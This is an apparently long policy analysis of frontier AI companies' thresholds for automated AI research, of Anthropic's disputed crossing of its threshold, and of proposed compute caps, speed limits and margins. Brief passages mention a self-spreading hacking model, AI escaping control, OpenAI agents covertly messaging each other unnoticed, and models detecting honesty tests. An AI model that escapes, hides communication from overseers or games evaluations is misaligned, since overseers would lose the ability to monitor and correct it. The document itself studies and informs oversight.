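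Before AI research is fully automated, someone might still release a small self-copying model that nobody manages to remove completely. A program that spreads by hacking does not need to be good at research, and hacking ability has improved quickly. Such a model would be a lasting and perhaps very costly nuisance, but it would resemble a persistent computer virus more than a loss of human control, because governments could still shut down the data centers where developers train more powerful models.

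If automated AI research does come first, AI that cannot be stopped may follow soon after. Faster research would also improve the skills a system needs to escape and survive. The agents doing that research would be working inside AI companies, close to the model weights and the largest computing clusters. In July, OpenAI took weeks to notice what its agents were doing inside the company.

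## Company thresholds for automated AI research and the dispute over whether one was crossed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that describes a level of automated AI research and the precautions the company will take when it reaches that level. These policies are the most concrete attempts so far to define the earlier line in advance. Each company judges for itself whether it has crossed its line, and in November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had.

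### What the three policies count as crossing

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives two ways to reach the threshold for automated AI research, as Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, meaning Anthropic observes or expects as much improvement in one year as it would otherwise have made in two.

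The doubling counts only if the new pace is twice what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest progress it has sustained without such help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase, so a doubling that came only from hiring or buying chips would not count. It must also seem likely that the trend, if it continued, would bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic notes that doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling its researchers' productivity. Cotra calculates that doubling the pace takes something like a tenfold gain in labor.

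OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets two thresholds for automated AI research. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would conclude that a model had reached this level if it saw either a superhuman research agent or a sustained speedup in progress. The speedup would have to produce a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and continue for several months.

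Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, treats acceleration and automation as separate levels.

| Company and level | What counts as crossing | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace the whole research staff, or progress doubles | Closer monitoring of AI development, security research, alignment assessments and public reports |
| OpenAI, High | Every researcher has the equivalent of a mid-career engineer as an assistant | Strong protection of the model weights |
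| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or five times the 2024 pace for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past | Better security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same, with stricter security |

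Only OpenAI's Critical level calls for a halt, and it is set at a late stage of automation. It describes progress at five times the 2024 pace, at which a company would make a year's worth of progress in about ten weeks. Anthropic's threshold comes much earlier, but crossing it does not oblige the company to stop. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially", which leaves it wide discretion. Its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached, according to the forecasting service FutureSearch.

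Job titles are also hard to use as thresholds. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a long-standing goal separate from the levels in its framework. The same forecasters gave only a 43% chance that it had reached this milestone, largely because they could not tell whether the system was "autonomous" in the required sense. OpenAI's High level, which uses a mid-career engineer as its benchmark, raises similar questions because a model may write code faster than any engineer but still need more supervision than most.

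### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic's 2025 policy had two levels. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The higher level was a "dramatic acceleration" in effective compute (computing power combined with better algorithms). It required the effective compute of the world's most capable model to grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated the average growth at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly 1,000-fold in one year.

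The July 2026 text keeps the idea of a doubling but compares Anthropic's progress with its own past instead of with the leading models of the whole industry. The new measure suits the company's data better and can detect acceleration at Anthropic that the rest of the field doesn't share. But it depends on records that only Anthropic has, whereas outsiders could have estimated the old measure from public models. Neither route in the July text mentions an entry-level researcher. A model now has to be able to replace the entire research staff, which is a much higher bar.

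The consequences of crossing a threshold also changed. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had promised to hold back if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3, from early 2026, dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports an exchange in which the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized the company for this change. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility and pointed to sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying Mythos.

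In his review of the August *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls the new wording on automated research harder to parse but acceptable. He is more concerned about how companies now treat thresholds. He expects a leading company to rewrite a threshold it has technically crossed in a harmless way, and to act as though it had crossed one if it becomes dangerous without technically doing so. On that view, thresholds are a fair guide to what a company worries about but a poor guide to what it will do on a given day. He would allow companies to relax a rule when they have good evidence, but thinks they should need far better reasons than they do now, especially when they are about to break the rule.

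There is a case for the flexibility, because Anthropic wrote the 2025 wording before anyone had seen research agents at work, and a company that kept every early guess might guard against the wrong thing. But a company learns that a threshold is badly drawn at about the same time as the threshold becomes inconvenient, so the two reasons for changing it are hard to separate.

### The February report

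Anthropic now publishes a risk report every few months arguing that its current models are safe enough. The February 2026 report concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Most of the company's tests could no longer distinguish between strong models, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

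METR did not think the report supported its conclusion. It doubted the survey's design and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". With only 16 people surveyed, one answer is more than 6% of the total. Its more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. A survey that asks whether a model can replace a researcher will miss this, because a laboratory can double its pace without replacing any researchers.

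METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had since shown that Opus 4.6 could not do research by itself in the fields that mattered, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. A company can therefore reach the right answer about one model with an argument that would fail for a later one. The July threshold has a separate route for acceleration, which covers the case that METR said was missing.

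### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next risk report, published on August 14, covered models that existed on July 15. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before because its best task-based tests had reached their limits, as ai.rud.is notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic also revealed a model, "Model 2", that it was using internally and did not plan to release. Anthropic's measures of it are hard to reconcile. Mowshowitz reads the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index as putting Model 2 only 1.5 points ahead of the best released model, about a month's progress. But Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic specialized Model 2 for research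 and left out other skills. If so, a general index would understate progress in the abilities that matter most for this threshold.

Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The confidential version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the confidential figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought readers would have learned more if Anthropic had called the result roughly two.

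The sentence in the public report was probably true, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold. Readers could not tell a company at 1.3 from one at 1.97, which could cross the threshold within weeks.

METR published its review on November 5. It agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had crossed its early-warning threshold by July 15. According to Zinner, METR also reported that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed it by then.

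These findings are compatible. An early-warning threshold should take effect while the danger is still small, because a company that waited until the risk was high would have no time left to prepare. METR's agreement about the risk is important evidence for Anthropic's side, and it means a late declaration in July probably did no great harm. It doesn't show that a late declaration would be harmless next time, when the models are more capable.

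The review appeared 113 days after the date it covered. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made more progress in that time than it used to make in seven months.

### From "may imminently meet" to "have met"

During the same weeks, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors in a prospectus. It revised the passage on acceleration twice in about two weeks.

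| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's risk report puts the acceleration from AI below a factor of two as of July 15 |
| Late September | Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 gives a speedup of at least 1.5 |
| October 26 | The prospectus warns that Anthropic may not identify a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| November 2 | Anthropic adds that this has already happened to it, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
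| November 5 | METR finds that the pace had about doubled by October |
| November 9 | Anthropic states that its new model, Mythos 5.2, has probably not met the threshold |
| November 10 | Anthropic states in the prospectus that it has met the threshold |

The last two statements are consistent because they are about different things. The system card covers one model, Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic did not think was close to replacing its research staff. In the filing, Anthropic assesses its progress as a whole. It based its determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones.

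This use of forecasts is the most valuable feature of the July wording because it could let Anthropic declare the threshold sooner. Benchmark scores measure a model only after researchers have built it, so a trend in those scores shows the pace of past work. A company that waited for a clear trend would always declare the threshold late.

Forecasts are also harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic redacted the ones METR saw. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination on the company's website. The clearest admission appeared in the prospectus before it appeared in any safety document, perhaps because companies can be liable for misleading statements in a prospectus.

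### How much proof a threshold needs

Nobody at Anthropic or METR seems to have disputed the basic figure for July by much, but they disagreed over how to describe it. If the central estimate is 1.97 and more likely too high than too low, the chance that the true figure exceeds two is below a half, though it may still be large. A rule that takes effect when a crossing is more likely than not would therefore not have applied in July, while a rule that takes effect when the company can no longer rule out a crossing would have applied by then, and perhaps months earlier.

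Because this measure is so noisy, how sure a company must be before it acts matters more than the number in the threshold. METR's estimate of the acceleration by October ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times. A company that wanted to be 95% sure its pace had doubled might have to wait until it had tripled. One that acted on a 5% chance of doubling would act on nearly every upward fluctuation. For an early warning, where the precautions are fairly easy to take and the danger may be irreversible, the sensible standard is closer to 5% than to 95%.

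### Twice as fast as what?

Whether progress has doubled also depends on the baseline. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest progress the company had sustained without much help from AI. If Anthropic's fastest earlier progress was 20% faster than its average, progress 1.9 times as fast as the average would be only about 1.6 times as fast as the earlier best.

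The threshold also depends on what caused earlier gains. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its 2025 speedup, though it thought its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trends since. If non-AI factors had raised the pace by 30% for long enough to count as sustained, the baseline would be 1.3 times the original pace, and a doubling would require 2.6 times the original. If AI had caused the same increase, the baseline would remain at the original pace, and a doubling would require only 2 times that. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement of current progress but disagree about the threshold because they attribute the 2025 speedup to different causes.

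Cotra concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She compared METR's findings about the past year with the two main conditions in the July policy. Her conclusion is about the autumn, so it doesn't conflict with the METR staff who doubted that the company had crossed the threshold by July 15. Anthropic reached the same conclusion four days later, but it reasoned from its expectations.

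Cotra's reading is reasonable, but it depends on assuming that METR's comparison period, which may have been unusually slow, is a fair substitute for the one in the policy. A policy could avoid some of this dispute by publishing a fixed number as the baseline in advance, as the 2025 version did with its 35-fold annual growth, though that number may turn out to measure the wrong thing.

### Who gets to decide

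Anthropic defined the threshold, holds the evidence and decides whether the threshold has been crossed. It also has strong reasons to want automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as presenting recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan and warning investors that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Most safety thresholds mark a dangerous level that a company hopes never to reach, but Anthropic is spending heavily to reach this one.

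Outside reviewers provide a partial check, but the terms they work under vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions. METR had far more access for its November assessment, but found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing everything would have better informed the dispute but might not have settled it.

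Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report.

Anthropic deserves some credit. It invited METR in, let it publish an unwelcome finding, and then declared that it had met the threshold, even though the July wording gave it plenty of grounds to keep arguing. The public knows about this case because Anthropic was unusually open. Outsiders have no comparable evidence about acceleration at Google DeepMind or most other developers.

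### What Anthropic has to do now

Once Anthropic has met the threshold, it plans to work toward what it calls "eyes on everything". The company would record all critical activity in AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behavior by employees and AI systems. It had warned investors that as Claude speeds up its work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" until no person or group can understand and control them. This warning comes close to describing a point of no return. Such monitoring might have caught OpenAI's agents in May, when they first began leaving each other messages, but it depends on one set of AI systems to report on another.

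The other plans include ambitious security research and systematic alignment assessments, in which staff examine a model's internal workings and try to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic also aims to find ways around its own safeguards more effectively than all the outside participants in its bug-bounty programs combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had done this for its biological-weapons safeguards by October 6, about three months ahead of schedule and five weeks before it declared the threshold met. This work was useful, but those safeguards protect against misuse by customers and do little about research that moves too fast to supervise.

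The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic has said that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Those recommendations therefore depend on an agreement with competitors, and there is currently no such agreement.

According to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), Anthropic stated in the November 2 filing that it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build new frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It was considering changes to its policy to preserve human control. A laboratory can meet the threshold for acceleration well before it has to decide whether to allow such autonomy, so Anthropic still has time to write a rule, though less than it had before the pace of research doubled.

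### A six-week delay

At the end of November, Anthropic went further than its policy required. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He explained that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than Anthropic could then provide, and that the company wanted time to improve the protection of the model weights in particular (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the decision.

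A month earlier, Mowshowitz had taken the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did, so the delay was a change. Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the essay as a sequel to Amodei's September essay, in which he called for slower AI development.

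Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. This estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could easily be several times too high or too low. Still, one would expect the postponement to be much shorter than the delay, because competitors lose no time and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic will start the run in January with better methods than it had in November, so it should recover much of the lost time.

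In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland of the AI Futures Project calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Amodei still considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. He believes that developers can build AI safely and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first.

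The delay barely slowed progress by this estimate, but the estimate does not measure security or alignment, which Amodei said the delay was meant to improve. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, that could matter a lot, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Outsiders will have trouble judging whether it succeeded, since companies have good reason to keep the details of their security secret. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which might slow the company more than the delay.

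Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. That is about long enough for METR to measure a model's time horizon before the model helps build its successor, but far too short for another eleven-week assessment of the pace of research.

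## Proposals to set the limit earlier and how large a margin to leave

Amodei also asked Congress to make all AI companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a breakthrough model before using it to develop the next one, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The restriction would begin when a new model could start contributing to research, however far it was from superintelligence.

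Other proposals also set a limit well below superintelligence. They base it on the computation used in training, the share of AI research that AI does, or how fast AI is improving.

### Limits on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that Barnett co-wrote, defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty's limits are meant to take effect much earlier, before AI can automate AI research. The drafters say nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so they would have states give up any activity that materially advances toward superintelligence.

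They would have preferred to limit models by ability, but because nobody can predict that before training, they chose limits on computation and hardware, which inspectors can check:

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
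| Training a new model | Less than 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Further training of an older model | More than 10^23 operations | Forbidden |
| Owning connected AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Owners must keep them in a monitored facility |

Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so someone with a small unmonitored cluster could not easily train a forbidden model.

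The cap of 10^24 floating-point operations is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025. The drafters expected models below the cap to be safe with the algorithms of that time, and they wanted "a buffer against algorithmic progress." To protect that buffer, they would also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites and on more efficient chips. Work on narrow applications such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis could continue.

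The drafters would let people keep running existing models, which in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing research. If METR is right that AI has caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, that judgment is now out of date. A treaty that let people use today's models would also have to specify which uses are allowed.

### Limits on automated research

In 2024 an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed a more direct rule that no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), a paper from an expert workshop, points out that nobody has settled what meaningful approval would require.

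The paper describes two thresholds. Once AI agents significantly automate or speed up AI development, developers should still understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems. They should also be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, and they should promptly tell their governments about any catastrophic risks that result. Once AI could rapidly improve itself to a catastrophic level of ability, developers should also have security strong enough to keep anyone from stealing their software.

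The thresholds are meant to help people communicate about the risk, and crossing one does not require a halt. These demands are modest, and the security demand may come too late, because a company can't build strong security in the few weeks after it discovers that its models are improving rapidly. It would have to start well before the second threshold.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US nonprofit, is trying to define a threshold that could trigger action. Its *IST Launches RSI Initiative* announces an initial grant of $875,000 for the work and notes that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

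Configuration matters because the same model can be an ordinary coding assistant in one company and part of a closed loop in another, depending on what it may change without approval. A ban on all use of AI to improve AI, regardless of configuration, would cover everyday programming tools.

A more detailed scheme appears in 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. It increases the restrictions as AI takes over more of the research:

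| Level | What the AI does | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists with ordinary research | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Optimizes toward a fixed goal | Isolated systems and saved logs |
| 3 | Proposes hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limits on resources and permissions, and outside tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research | A special license and continuous audits |
| 5 | Completes the whole loop of self-improvement | A ban in principle on unsupervised development, with international review of every experiment |

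The scheme would also divide the loop between separate systems, so that no single AI could propose a change, make it and judge the result. People would have to approve every major change before it took effect. Licensing and audits come before the ban, which gives regulators some warning. But a large company has projects at several levels at once and would have an incentive to describe each as belonging to a lower one.

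### Limits on speed

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. Governments could also require adequate monitoring before a company expands its automated research, and work with data centers on ways to pause particular research jobs. Some automated research might have to run on networks with no outside connection, which would address the other danger, that an AI escapes its developer's control.

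The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the ability to "pace" automated research but did not define the word. A report from the think tank Institute for Progress, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), proposes a definition. The government would specify which research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips from those activities to safety research, defenses or wider use of existing AI.

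Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. Fist and colleagues want to prevent jumps as large as Anthropic's Mythos from arriving every day, which leaves room for a great deal of acceleration. They also leave the thresholds for later analysis, so the plan does not yet say where the limit is. They do offer criteria for policies that governments could adopt now. Such policies should:

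- target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring other benefits, if the danger turns out to be small
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse

### What governments can see now

None of these limits would work if governments could not see how companies use AI internally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models. But Fist and colleagues point out that neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research, and neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident.

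Two bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover an internal model that "when unprompted" has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Read literally, that wording might exclude the most common case, in which a model does research because staff told it to.

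Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to give officials and outside auditors standard figures on research automation. Fist and colleagues would let companies choose whether to publish such figures, and would legally require public disclosure only of matters such as risk management and incidents. Voluntary publication may be enough for studying trends, but a government can't enforce a speed limit if the company decides which figures to release, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

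### How long a margin lasts

Under a compute cap, the margin is the computation needed to train a dangerous model divided by the computation the cap allows. Better algorithms reduce the first number. If they become g times as efficient each year, a margin of M lasts

ln M / ln g years

The draft treaty uses an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a tenfold margin lasts about 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3). Chan and colleagues' figure of one doubling every 4.5 months equals a 6.3-fold gain each year, and the highest estimate Barnett cites is 60-fold.

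| Yearly gain in efficiency | Tenfold margin | Hundredfold margin | Tenfold margin if research runs ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months | 2.5 months |
| 6.3-fold | 15 months | 30 months | 1.5 months |
| 60-fold | 6.7 months | 13.5 months | 3 weeks |

If research becomes ten times faster, the margin lasts a tenth as long, and making the margin ten times larger only doubles the time it lasts. Governments therefore can't easily make up for fast research by lowering the cap.

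Progress can also come in jumps. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2. One discovery of that size would cut a tenfold margin to 1.4-fold, which would last less than four months even at the threefold rate.

The treaty's buffer has been shrinking since August 2025. At the threefold rate, 10^24 operations now achieve what took about 4 × 10^24 then, more than DeepSeek-V3 used. At Chan and colleagues' rate, the equivalent is about 12 × 10^24. If restrictions on research slowed algorithmic progress to a tenth of the threefold rate, a tenfold margin would last about 21 years. The restrictions therefore matter at least as much as the cap, and an automated researcher that inspectors could not find would undermine both.

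### The time it takes to respond

A margin also has to cover the time governments take to act. The draft treaty gives states 120 days just to locate their large chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. If a full response took six months while AI research ran at ten times today's pace, AI would advance as much in that time as it would in five years at today's pace.

If p is the pace of research relative to today's and t is the response time in years, the margin has to be at least g^(p × t). For a six-month response, this gives:

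| Pace of research | 3-fold yearly gain | 6.3-fold yearly gain | 60-fold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 1.7-fold | 2.5-fold | 7.7-fold |
| Twice today's pace | 3-fold | 6.3-fold | 60-fold |
| Ten times today's pace | 243-fold | about 10,000-fold | about 780 million-fold |

With a cap of 10^24 operations and progress at ten times today's pace, a six-month response would be fast enough only if danger began above about 2.4 × 10^26 operations at the lowest rate, or 10^28 at the middle rate. At the highest rate, no practical cap would leave enough room. Nobody knows where the danger begins, so the margin would also have to allow for errors in estimating that point and for sudden discoveries.

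The table also shows why a speed limit could be valuable. At the middle rate, holding research to twice today's pace would cut the necessary margin from about 10,000-fold to about sixfold. But governments would have to measure the pace to enforce the limit, and METR could measure it only roughly at Anthropic.

These calculations assume a steady rate of improvement and a definite level of danger, neither of which is realistic. They are more useful for comparing policies than for choosing a number.

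### Measuring the buffer from superintelligence

Governments might forbid superintelligence and require developers to stop at a line two years below it at today's pace of progress. At that pace, governments would have two years to respond if a developer ignored the line. If automated research had already raised the pace tenfold, they would have about ten weeks. If the tenfold increase came halfway between the line and superintelligence, the first half would take a year and the second about five weeks.

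A buffer that looks large when measured in capabilities can therefore be very short in time. If governments instead measured it back from the point at which AI greatly speeds up research, developers would cross most of it at roughly the present pace, so a buffer of two years' progress would last close to two years.

How much this matters depends on how much research speeds up. If automation made research only 30% faster, the two-year buffer would still last about 18 months, and governments could compensate by making it somewhat larger. If research doubled in speed, the buffer would last one year. The case for measuring from automated research is strongest if a tenfold acceleration is likely, and the growth models don't establish whether it is.

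### Whether AI has already passed the limit

AI development may already have reached the point where an early limit was meant to apply. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee said the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running experiments that people direct. 凤凰网 reports that the head of Google DeepMind said recursive self-improvement is already working inside Google, where one generation of AI helps design, build and test the next.

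The same article gives figures that suggest a less complete change. By September, AI had written 91.3% of Google DeepMind's code changes, but only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add code to a shared project) were fully autonomous, meaning that people gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. By almost any reading, AI has already passed a limit set at "substantial help with research", but no one has publicly shown it passing a limit set at research without people.

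Governments can also set limits below the current level. The treaty proposal cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent, because it required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The comparison is imperfect, since officials can watch a ship being dismantled but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The proposal would therefore limit further training of older models. This would stop developers from making large improvements to those models, but it would do much less about the research the models can already perform.

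If AI has already passed the limit, governments have less margin left. They then have reason to act sooner and to be skeptical of a rule that assumes present models are harmless because they were harmless when the rule was written.

### What an early stop would give up

A halt would delay new medicines and economic growth, and under the draft treaty it could last for decades. The treaty's exemptions for drug discovery and other narrow uses would preserve some of these benefits, but not those that require more capable general systems. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would delay the benefits far less, but would also provide far less protection if safety problems took years to solve.

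A more specific objection is that automated researchers could do the safety research needed to make further progress safe. The drafters reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and that people may be unable to trust their work. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) adds that automation favors capabilities over safety because a computer can check whether a program works, but nobody has a reliable test for whether a system is honest. The best reported scores on one widely used coding benchmark rose from about 20% to more than 85% in less than two years.

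Tests of a model's honesty are also unreliable if the model detects them. Lermen cites measurements of Mythos Preview's internal activity that found signs of test awareness in 29% of transcripts, although this awareness was explicit in the model's output in only about 1%.

Some safety research has measurable goals, such as the weak-to-strong training at which Anthropic's agents outperformed people. An early stop would therefore prevent some useful safety work. This objection is strongest against a ban on all automated research and weaker against a plan like that of Fist and colleagues, which would move computing power from risky research to safety. But under such a plan, a company could label almost any research as safety work, since understanding a model better often helps to make it more capable.

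### Vague rules, evasion and abuse

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) questions what "self" refers to. A law has to define the term, because a company may use one model to write code, another to design experiments and a third to train the next generation. If the law forbade only systems that modify themselves, the company could say that none of its models does this.

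A requirement for human approval is just as easy to evade if approval means clicking a button. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI researchers could produce about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 people reading full-time could get through about 100 million words. They could approve every major decision and still see only about one ten-thousandth of the work. Summaries would help, but another AI system would have to write them.

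A compute cap is much clearer but is a weak guide to what a model can do. Field and colleagues' interviewees saw the same trade-off in red lines. Governments could reduce the problem by combining limits, such as a cap on training compute and a license for large-scale automated research, because a company that evaded one might still be subject to another.

Giving regulators more power also creates more opportunities for abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed rule to slow every company except one it favored. The draft treaty would forbid states to fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and an international body could redefine what is prohibited. The drafters cite as precedent the US law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it. Courts have never settled whether that law violates freedom of speech, because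 the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it.

The drafters answer that the present course is a greater threat to freedom, since between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This reply is strong if superintelligence is near and someone can control it. To anyone who doubts either, the surveillance is a definite harm with a speculative benefit. Narrow reporting rules are easier to defend because they are useful even if AI progress never accelerates.

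### Rivals who do not comply

The drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want a treaty that covers every country, enforced first by sanctions and, if necessary, by other action to disrupt a forbidden project.

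A legal waiting period in one country would have a similar but milder weakness. By Raschka's figures, a 90-day freeze could use up most of the lead that the best closed models have over open-weight ones if research stopped completely. However, companies could continue their research with their staff and older models.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a game in which each party must choose whether to start recursive self-improvement while another faces the same choice. He also argues that people lack clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes. If both parties would rather wait together than win, each needs only good evidence that the other is waiting, which inspections can provide. If either would rather win, the agreement also needs penalties large enough to make that party prefer waiting.

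An early limit is harder to enforce in one respect, because more companies and countries can cross it. But it makes a single violation less dangerous. If the cap is set at a tenth of the dangerous level of computation, someone who secretly trains a model with five times the permitted amount is still below that level, and other governments have time to respond. If the limit is superintelligence itself, the first violation may leave them no chance to respond.
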